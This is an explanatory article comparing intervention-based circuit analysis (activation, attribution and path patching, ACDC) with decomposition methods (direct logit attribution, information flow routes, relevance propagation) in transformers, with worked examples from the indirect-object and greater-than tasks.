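# Changing activations or decomposing them: off-distribution states and linear approximation in circuit analysis

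## How researchers find which parts of a network produce a behaviour

Circuit analysis is the search for the small set of parts in a trained neural network that produces a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network as well as its outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. When a language model completes a sentence correctly, nobody can look up the line of code responsible, because the behaviour comes from numbers produced by training.

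An activation is the vector (the list of numbers) that one part of a network computes on a given input. A component is any part whose importance someone wants to measure. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour.

Researchers look for circuits in two ways. Intervention methods change an activation, rerun the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes. Decomposition methods leave the run unchanged and split its output into shares, one for each component or each input word. The intervention approach came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for tracing how a cause works through intermediate steps. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used it to study how individual parts of a model carry gender bias. Decomposition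 has roots in work on classifiers, where it usually produced a heat map of the input features behind a classification, according to *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025).

### Inside a transformer

The experiments here use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It starts by looking up a vector for each token and adding a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors each have 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have used heavily since.

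The sum of the two is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Nothing overwrites anything. After the last layer, the stream at any position is a plain sum:

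final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still in the residual stream at layer 9, unless a component in between adds its negative. Any early component can therefore influence any later one, even if their layers aren't adjacent.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream at every position so far by two more matrices to get keys and values. Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information comes from each position.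 The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information to be moved, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

When one score in a softmax is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and a small change in the score barely shifts it. The same happens when a weight is close to 0. This is called saturation, and it means the slope is almost zero even though a large enough change in the score would have a large effect.

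Each layer also has an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small network within the network), which comes after the attention heads and works on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as pattern detectors, so each neuron adds its vector to the stream in proportion to how well the stream matches its pattern.

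The model normalises the residual stream before each attention block, before each MLP, and once more before the output. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a very large output from one component shrinks the normalised contributions of all the others.

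Finally, to make its prediction, the model multiplies the normalised stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so with the final divisor held fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per component. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues call the use of these terms direct logit attribution. It is the simplest decomposition method. Researchers multiply what a head added to the stream by the unembedding vector for a token to find how much the head raised or lowered that token's logit.

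### The indirect object task

Studies in this literature often use a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The task can be solved by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects so that they could run the same test thousands of times.

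The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

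Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains a practical advantage of the logit difference over the raw probability. Some components only indicate that the next token should be a name. They raise both names' logits by about the same amount, so the subtraction cancels their effect and leaves the effects of components that help determine which name it should be. The logit difference is also nearly linear in the final residual stream, which makes it convenient to decompose.

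GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Wang and colleagues reported a circuit that contains 26 of them. Some are active at the second "John" and detect that the name is repeated. Others, at the end of the sentence, use that signal to shift attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) still uses this task and the logit difference, on models as large as Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

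### Changing an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had in a run on another input. Researchers can apply it to the IOI sentence by following the recipe in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). They first run the model on a second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and store the activations. They then run the original prompt, but overwrite the output of the head under study with its stored value. The model recomputes everything after that head, and the researchers measure the logit difference again. They repeat the patched run for the next head.

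Write a for the component's original activation, a′ for the replacement, and M(·) for the measured output when the component has the value in brackets and everything downstream responds. The patching effect is

M(a′) − M(a)

If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.0, the effect is −2.5, and the head looks important.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The two sentences above have the same grammar, length and names, and differ only in who gives. A head that detects only that a position holds a name has nearly the same activation in both runs, so swapping the activations has almost no effect. To find such heads, a researcher needs a second prompt that changes more of the pattern, such as one with three unrelated names.

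The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The recipe above puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, and it tests whether the original activation was necessary. The reverse, denoising, puts an activation from the original prompt into the altered run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree completely. For example, a later component might fire only if heads A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either head then breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either signal is enough, denoising one head restores the behaviour, but noising one head doesn't break it. Studies that denoise often rescale the result, as Zhang and Nanda do in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), so that 0 means no recovery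 and 1 means that the patch fully restored the original logit difference.

The replacement need not come from a carefully chosen second prompt. Six kinds of value are in use:

- **Zero:** a vector of zeros.
- **Mean:** the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- **Resampled:** its activation on another input drawn at random.
- **Matched counterfactual:** its activation on a prompt that differs in one relevant detail, as with the swapped name above.
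- **Gaussian noise:** its activation after the researcher has added random noise to the embeddings of the key words.
- **Optimised constant:** a single fixed vector, found by gradient descent, that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value meant to remove the component's information. The replacement can be zero, a mean, a random sample or an optimised constant, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes. Researchers use terms loosely, and the same experiment may be called activation patching, causal tracing, resample ablation or an interchange intervention.

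Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean rather than with zero, because later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, and zero is an arbitrary substitute. They computed the means over sentences with three unrelated names. A mean over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is always repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove. They also averaged within each template to preserve the grammatical information at each position.

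### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output directly, or through later components that use what it adds to the residual stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of total and direct effects. The total effect of changing a component is the change in output when everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps its value from the original run.

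A three-node example shows the difference between total and direct effects. Suppose node A outputs 4, node B outputs half of A's value, and the final output Y is A + B. In the normal run, B is 2 and Y is 6. Setting A to zero also reduces B to zero, so Y falls to 0 and the total effect is −6. Setting A to zero while holding B at 2 gives a Y of 2, so the direct effect is −4 and the remaining −2 is the effect through B.

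Now suppose that B instead outputs 3 − A when that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the normal run A is 4, so B is 0 and Y is 4. Setting A to zero raises B to 3, which leaves Y at 3. The total effect is now only −1, while the direct effect is still −4. Here B is a backup component, one that contributes little until another is removed, and this offsetting is called self-repair.

In a transformer, total and direct effects are measured differently. Activation patching, with everything downstream recomputed, gives the total effect. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect without rerunning the model. Wang and colleagues also devised path patching, which measures the direct effect by letting the changed activation reach only a chosen target while keeping the other heads at their original values. Some components have no direct effect on the next-word prediction. For example, the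 heads that register the repeated name act at the second "John", so they can influence the prediction only through a later head that carries their information to the end of the sentence. Direct logit attribution would give them a score of zero, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates what activation patching would find without running the altered network. (The names are unhelpfully alike.) It relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that give how fast the measured output changes as each number in an activation changes. If the output behaved like a straight line between a and a′, the effect of the patch would be the slope times the distance:

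M(a′) − M(a) ≈ gradient of M at a · (a′ − a)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The researcher needs one ordinary run to get a, another to get a′, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so these three computations provide the estimates for every component.

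The straight-line assumption gives the correct total effect in one version of the three-node network but not in the other. When B halves A's output, Y rises by 1.5 for every unit of A. A changes by −4, so the estimate is −6, which equals the true total effect because the network is linear. When B is the backup, its output stays at zero for values of A near 4, so B contributes nothing to the gradient there and the slope of Y is 1. The estimate is therefore −4, but the true total effect is −1.

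A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two inputs, which captures some of the curvature but requires more passes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score backward layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs under fixed rules that aim to keep the total constant. Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients and multiplies them by the same difference, a′ − a.

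### What each method costs

Activation patching takes one forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output, for each component on each prompt. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. Relevance patching takes the same number of passes as attribution patching.

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes in total. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. By his calculation, attribution patching therefore uses about 30,000 times less compute. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads or layers first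 and split up only those that mattered.

Patching components one at a time takes longer as the components get smaller, because there are more of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers in open models of two to four billion parameters. Each of those can be patched in turn in an afternoon. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, give the extreme case of Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, where a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations and each would need its own forward pass.

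Even that sweep would test components only one at a time, and the effect of changing several together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account would have to intervene on every possible subset of n components, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³. Nobody does this, so every practical method relies on a guess about which combinations are worth trying.

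Many researchers combine the two kinds of patching by scoring every component with attribution patching, then using activation patching to test those with the largest estimated effects. Kramár and colleagues call this second step verification. It catches components whose effects were overestimated, but misses those whose effects were wrongly estimated to be near zero, because they are never tested. This is why Nanda worries more about false negatives than false positives.

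### Two ways to go wrong

An intervention can give later components an activation, or a combination of activations, that the network never produces on ordinary text. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, and the change they measure may reflect how the network behaves in unfamiliar conditions rather than how it normally reaches its answer. A decomposition describes the computation as it ran, but it uses slopes or fixed coefficients taken around that one run. It can score a component in a saturated region near zero, miss an effect that appears only when two components change together, and overlook a backup component that would have taken over if another had failed.

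## The case for changing activations and watching the output

To claim that a component causes a behaviour is to claim that the behaviour would change if the component did. Researchers who favour interventions therefore argue that the way to check the claim is to change the component and see whether the behaviour changes. Correlation isn't enough, because an attention head's output could track the repeated name in a sentence perfectly even if nothing downstream used it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in an activation. A probe can succeed even if the activation plays no part in the model's behaviour.

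Networks are also easier to experiment on than other systems with huge numbers of interacting parts, such as weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can measure every part exactly and set it to any value. Geiger and colleagues therefore think claims about networks should meet a very high standard of experimental proof.

### Checking an algorithm against a network

In one sense, a network's weights and activations already explain every output, but nobody can understand a behaviour from billions of numbers. People want a short algorithm and some assurance that the network follows it. Under causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, an algorithm describes the network faithfully if interventions on the algorithm have the same results as the matching interventions on the network.

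The basic experiment is activation patching, which the theory calls an interchange intervention. It needs a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the new value. In notation close to that of *PLOT* (2026), a recent method for matching algorithms to networks, the output is

N(base; do(A ← A(source)))

The do-operator means that the researcher sets A by hand, whatever its usual causes would have made it, and lets everything after it respond.

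Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. They built a small network by hand to do the same thing. Four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to the result for the first pair, and another four to the result for the second.

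Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False. Copying the second pair's result from the source to the base gives the algorithm two matching pairs, so it outputs True. The network also outputs True when the researchers copy the activations of the four corresponding neurons. This is a demanding test because neither input gives True by itself.

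With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source, and this network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. For trained networks, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree. As *PLOT* notes, a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested. The average also doesn't show whether an algorithm that scores 90% is slightly unreliable on all inputs, or right about most of them and useless for one kind. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the results of individual interventions to separate the inputs where an interpretation works from those where it fails.

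Ablation fits into the same theory, but Geiger and colleagues note that it can show only whether a network uses a concept, not how. Patching can be more specific. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the same phrase in Italian locates those that register the language.

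### Necessary and sufficient components

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Noising tests for necessity, and denoising tests for sufficiency.

Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and a later component C produces the behaviour when it outputs 1. C might need both inputs to be 1 (A AND B) or at least one (A OR B).

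| Experiment | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone | Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues |
| Noise A and B | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| Denoise A alone | Nothing returns | Behaviour returns |
| Denoise A and B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. Only noising components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B in the OR circuit, while only denoising them one at a time would miss both in the AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both structures in real transformers, with AND occurring where a later head depends on an earlier one and OR where several heads do the same job.

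Calling a component "sufficient" also doesn't mean that it produces the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". If the altered prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize". But the neuron's stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so denoising shows only that the neuron's output carries everything the answer needs. Noising identifies the head as well, because the behaviour stops without it.

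### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit

The best-known use of these ideas on a language model is the IOI study by Wang and colleagues. They started at the output and worked backwards. At each stage they asked which heads directly affected the part they had just found, and answered with path patching. For a given head and a given target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original sentence and an altered one with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
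2. Run the original sentence again. Give the head its output from the altered sentence, hold every other head at its original value, and record what the target receives.
3. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the target, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference measures how much that one route matters. The researchers averaged it over more than 200 pairs of sentences. MLPs respond normally in step 2, so a "direct" route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

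When the target was the final residual stream, only a few heads had a large effect, all in the last layers. Patching three of them, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at each name by a head's value and output matrices and looked at which tokens the result would promote. The name itself was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, and the researchers speculate that this helps the model hedge its predictions.

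Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They targeted the name movers' queries and found four heads, which they named S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John"). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Two more rounds of this procedure led back to the heads that detect the repetition of "John".

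| Heads | Number | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
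| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Replace the name movers after ablation |

Patching also showed what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues suspected two signals, one for the repeated name (the token signal) and one for where it first appeared (the position signal). They wrote source sentences that reversed one signal or both, and patched the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The logit difference was normally 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the token signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed, which means the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by about as much as it had been lower before. Adding a fixed effect for each signal predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit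 difference. An importance score could not have shown this, and the result is probably the study's best example of what patching can do.

The circuit doesn't cover the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first hurt performance only slightly, but removing all of these later MLPs left the model unable to do the task.

Simpler patching would have missed important parts of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time. When they altered only the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected just one of the three name movers. When they altered the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the technique.

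### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the parts in X are left intact and everything else is mean-ablated. A backslash means "without".

To be faithful, a circuit C must do the task about as well as the full model M, so |F(M) − F(C)| must be small, where F is the logit difference. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

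An incomplete circuit can pass that test. If a model has two duplicate circuits and either is enough (an OR), a description that includes only one is perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to catch this. |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts. In the example, removing the known circuit leaves the description empty, while the model still works using the duplicate.

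A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only some of them. The gap was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But they also searched for damaging subsets by choosing one head at a time to widen the gap. It then reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by the paper's own standard.

Minimality requires every part v to contribute, meaning that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some subset K. The test removes K because a redundant head may matter only after its duplicates are gone. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but this is a low threshold, and some heads barely met it.

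Faithfulness alone proves little, as Wang and colleagues showed by comparing their full circuit with a cruder one. The cruder circuit had half as many heads and left out the backup and negative name movers, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Random removals and removals of whole classes showed that it was much less complete, although the targeted search did about equally serious damage to both circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit that omits some helpful heads and all the harmful ones may match the model's performance because the two errors cancel.

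Other evidence comes from changing only the input text. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Still, the result confirmed the prediction on ordinary text, which avoids the worry about off-distribution states.

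### Automating the search

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the technique into a general way to state and test claims about which routes through a network matter. Finding these routes by hand is slow, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC.

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the activation on each edge with its value from an altered prompt. It then measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The circuit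 consists of the edges that remain after all of them have been tested.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, which automates activation patching, on GPT-2 small with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model correctly favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, an example run recovered only heads already in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

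The method is fragile, however. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It can also miss redundant edges, as in the OR circuit. If two edges do the same job, deleting the first doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it and then has to keep the second, which leaves a circuit that is faithful but incomplete.

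### The objection to gradients

Computing a gradient takes far less compute than thousands of patched runs, so researchers who favor interventions need a reason not to rely on gradients. Li and Janson say that gradient-based importance scores are "inherently local (even when aggregated over many inputs)" and can therefore misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model.

Averaging slopes over more inputs doesn't solve the problem of saturation if every input falls in the region where the output is flat. Suppose the output equals a component's activation a when a is below 1, and stays at 1 when a is higher. If a is always between 3 and 5 on ordinary inputs, the slope is zero on every input, and the average over a million inputs is still zero. Yet setting a to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Intervening on a measures this effect directly.

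### Keeping the replacement natural

A large change to activations may push the network off-distribution. Interventionists' first response is to take replacement activations from real inputs that closely match the original input. Conmy and colleagues prefer these to zeros and means, citing an earlier argument that both take the model too far from activations it could produce.

Zhang and Nanda found some support for this on the IOI task. On ordinary sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the pattern held with the two names' roles exchanged. When they instead added Gaussian noise to that word's embedding, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Patching in the S-inhibition heads' original values fully restored the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after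 noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise broke the mechanism they wanted to study as well as removing information from it.

Matched inputs don't fully remove the problem. Li and Janson distinguish two harms a replacement can do: deleting information the model needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and inserting information that contradicts what the other components carry. Two prompts that share most of their words produce fewer contradictions, but they must differ somewhere, so some can remain. The formal theory has the same gap. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), agreement under interchange interventions is a restricted version of a stronger requirement and covers only certain internal states built from the values that inputs produce. Each value is natural, but a single state can combine values from different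 inputs.

In the toy network with the shapes, this does no harm. The neurons for each pair depend only on that pair, so a third real input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) would produce the same state as the patch. A language model has no such clean separation. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal, the patched heads steered the name movers away from the position of "Mary" and from the word "John". Both signals came from a real sentence, but in an ordinary IOI sentence they always point to the same name. The two effects still added up neatly, so the contradiction doesn't seem to have disrupted the network. Using real activations did not guarantee this, so the researchers had to run the experiment to find out.

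## The case for decomposing the computation as it ran

Patching changes the run that the researcher set out to explain. Researchers who favour decomposition try to account for the original run's output without changing the run. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, say they measure "contribution under the computation the model actually performed", which they distinguish from causal effect.

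In the three-node network with a backup, A's contribution differs from its causal effect. In the normal run the backup, B, outputs nothing, so A supplies all of the final output of 4. Setting A to zero lowers that output by only 1, because B then supplies 3. A researcher who wants to predict the result of removing A needs to know about this drop of 1. But it would be odd to say that A supplied only a quarter of the original 4, since B supplied none of it.

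In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) raise three objections to patching. Someone has to design prompts and contrasting prompts for every task, explaining even a single prediction takes many runs, and later components can compensate for a change and distort the measurement. They write that their own method is "not affected by self-repair issues, since we make no interventions". This is true because an ordinary run has no missing component for a backup to replace, but it also means their scores can't be used to detect backups.

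### Dividing up a logit

Decomposition is simplest at the last step, where each logit is a sum with one term per component once the divisor in the final normalization is fixed. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits this sum into terms for single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads (a channel is one entry of a head's value vector). The sum is exact, but the number of components that seem to matter depends on how the researcher treats negative terms.

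Suppose two components add 6 and 3 to a logit, thirty others add 1 each, and another thirty subtract 1 each. The net is 9, which equals the sum of the two largest contributions. The absolute values sum to 69, and it takes 56 components to reach 90% of that total.

Real models have even more cancellation than this. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the negative terms added up to a median of seven times the net. When he ignored signs, one prediction seemed to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components, but when he measured against the net, it rested on dozens. In his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction. He then used ablation to test how few were enough. Keeping eight components and zeroing all other neurons and channels at that position preserved the predicted token, whereas keeping eight random components never did in 115 predictions.

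Measuring against the net leaves out whatever opposed the prediction. Oskin regards most of that as housekeeping in the residual stream, but some of it can be part of the mechanism, as the negative name movers are in the IOI circuit.

### Information flow routes

Summing contributions at the output captures only direct effects. To account for the heads that detect the repeated name, a researcher has to trace contributions further back through the model, as Ferrando and Voita do with a graph.

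The nodes are states of the residual stream, one for each token position after each attention block and after each MLP. The edges are the vectors that add up to each state. A state that follows an MLP has two incoming edges, the previous state and the MLP's output. A state that follows an attention block has one edge from the previous state, plus one for each pair of a head and a position it attends to. A head can have a separate edge for each position because its output is a sum with one term per position, as long as the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor stay fixed at their values from the run.

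The search has three steps:

1. Start at the final state in the last position.
2. Score each vector that went into that state by its closeness to the total, and keep those that score above a threshold, such as 0.04.
3. Move to the states those vectors came from, and repeat until the routes reach the embeddings.

For a vector z that is one of the terms in a state y, the score is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

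importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / total proximity of all the terms

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). The length of y is 6, and the three vectors are at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from it. Their proximities are therefore 5, 2 and 0, and their importances are 71%, 29% and 0%. The third vector changed the total, but it gets no score because it points the other way.

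On IOI sentences, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. Several heads outside that circuit also appeared in almost every route. Ferrando and Voita found that these extra heads were equally active on sentences containing three different names, so their function isn't specific to the task. The previous token heads, which are in the published circuit, were also important for both kinds of sentence.

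Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI examples. That is about 100 times faster than ACDC, the automated patching search, which they say took 8 minutes.

### The choice of contrast

Activation patching measures a difference between two prompts, so its result depends on the choice of second prompt. Ferrando and Voita consider this a serious weakness. Their main example is the greater-than task, which uses prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first mapped the circuit for this task in 2023, used contrasting prompts in which the starting year ended in 01.

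When Ferrando and Voita ran their method on those contrasting prompts, the heads that mattered for the original task still mattered. They point out that a model still has to compare numbers after 01, since 00 would be wrong. When they changed the year's ending to 00, the greater-than heads became less important. A researcher looking for task-specific heads would therefore reach different conclusions from the two contrasts, even with the same model and original sentence.

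This is only indirect evidence against patching, because the scores came from information flow routes. The result with 01 has another possible explanation. A head that attends to the starting year could add equally large vectors to the stream in both runs, favouring numbers above 17 in the first run and above 1 in the second. Its importance score would barely change, but patching the second vector into the first run would change the prediction. In that case, patching would correctly identify the head.

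Heimersheim and Nanda agree that patching depends on the contrast, but they think this makes it more precise, because a researcher can choose which property to trace, as in their Colosseum example. They also warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

So the dependence on a contrast helps a researcher with a specific question, provided they report which contrast they used. But it is an obstacle when no obvious contrast exists, as with most sentences on the web. Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't need a contrasting prompt. They ran it on 1,000 web sentences with Llama 2-7B and found that heads attending to the previous token were among the most important in their layers. They also found that some of the most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on ordinary web text.

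However, the scores measure closeness to the residual stream, regardless of which token the researcher wants to explain. Chen and colleagues tested this on sentences with three different names. Information flow routes gave one name 7.2% of the credit both when that name was the target and when the target was an unrelated name. The scores therefore can't show whether a word supported or opposed a particular answer.

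### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a chosen output, such as a logit or logit difference, and assigns positive or negative relevance scores. Its guiding principle is conservation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) defines this as requiring the scores of all the inputs to add up to the output. LRP also applies conservation at every layer, so each layer passes on all the relevance it receives.

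For a linear layer, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to the output. Suppose y = 2a + 3b, with a = 1 and b = 2, so y = 8. If y has 4 units of relevance to pass on, a gets 4 × 2/8 = 1 unit, and b gets 4 × 6/8 = 3. This basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. LRP also has variants that reduce noise or favour positive contributions.

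Applying the gradient directly to a whole transformer breaks conservation, and Ali and colleagues traced the problem to LayerNorm and attention. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. The slope in the direction of the input is therefore close to zero, and multiplying input by gradient gives almost nothing. They proved that the fraction of relevance that survives is

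1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 gets through. In an attention head, the inputs affect the output both through the values and through the attention weights, and correlations between the two can make the total grow or shrink.

Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the LayerNorm divisor and the attention weights as constants. Jafari and colleagues combine these two rules with others:

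| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two activations | Give each factor half |

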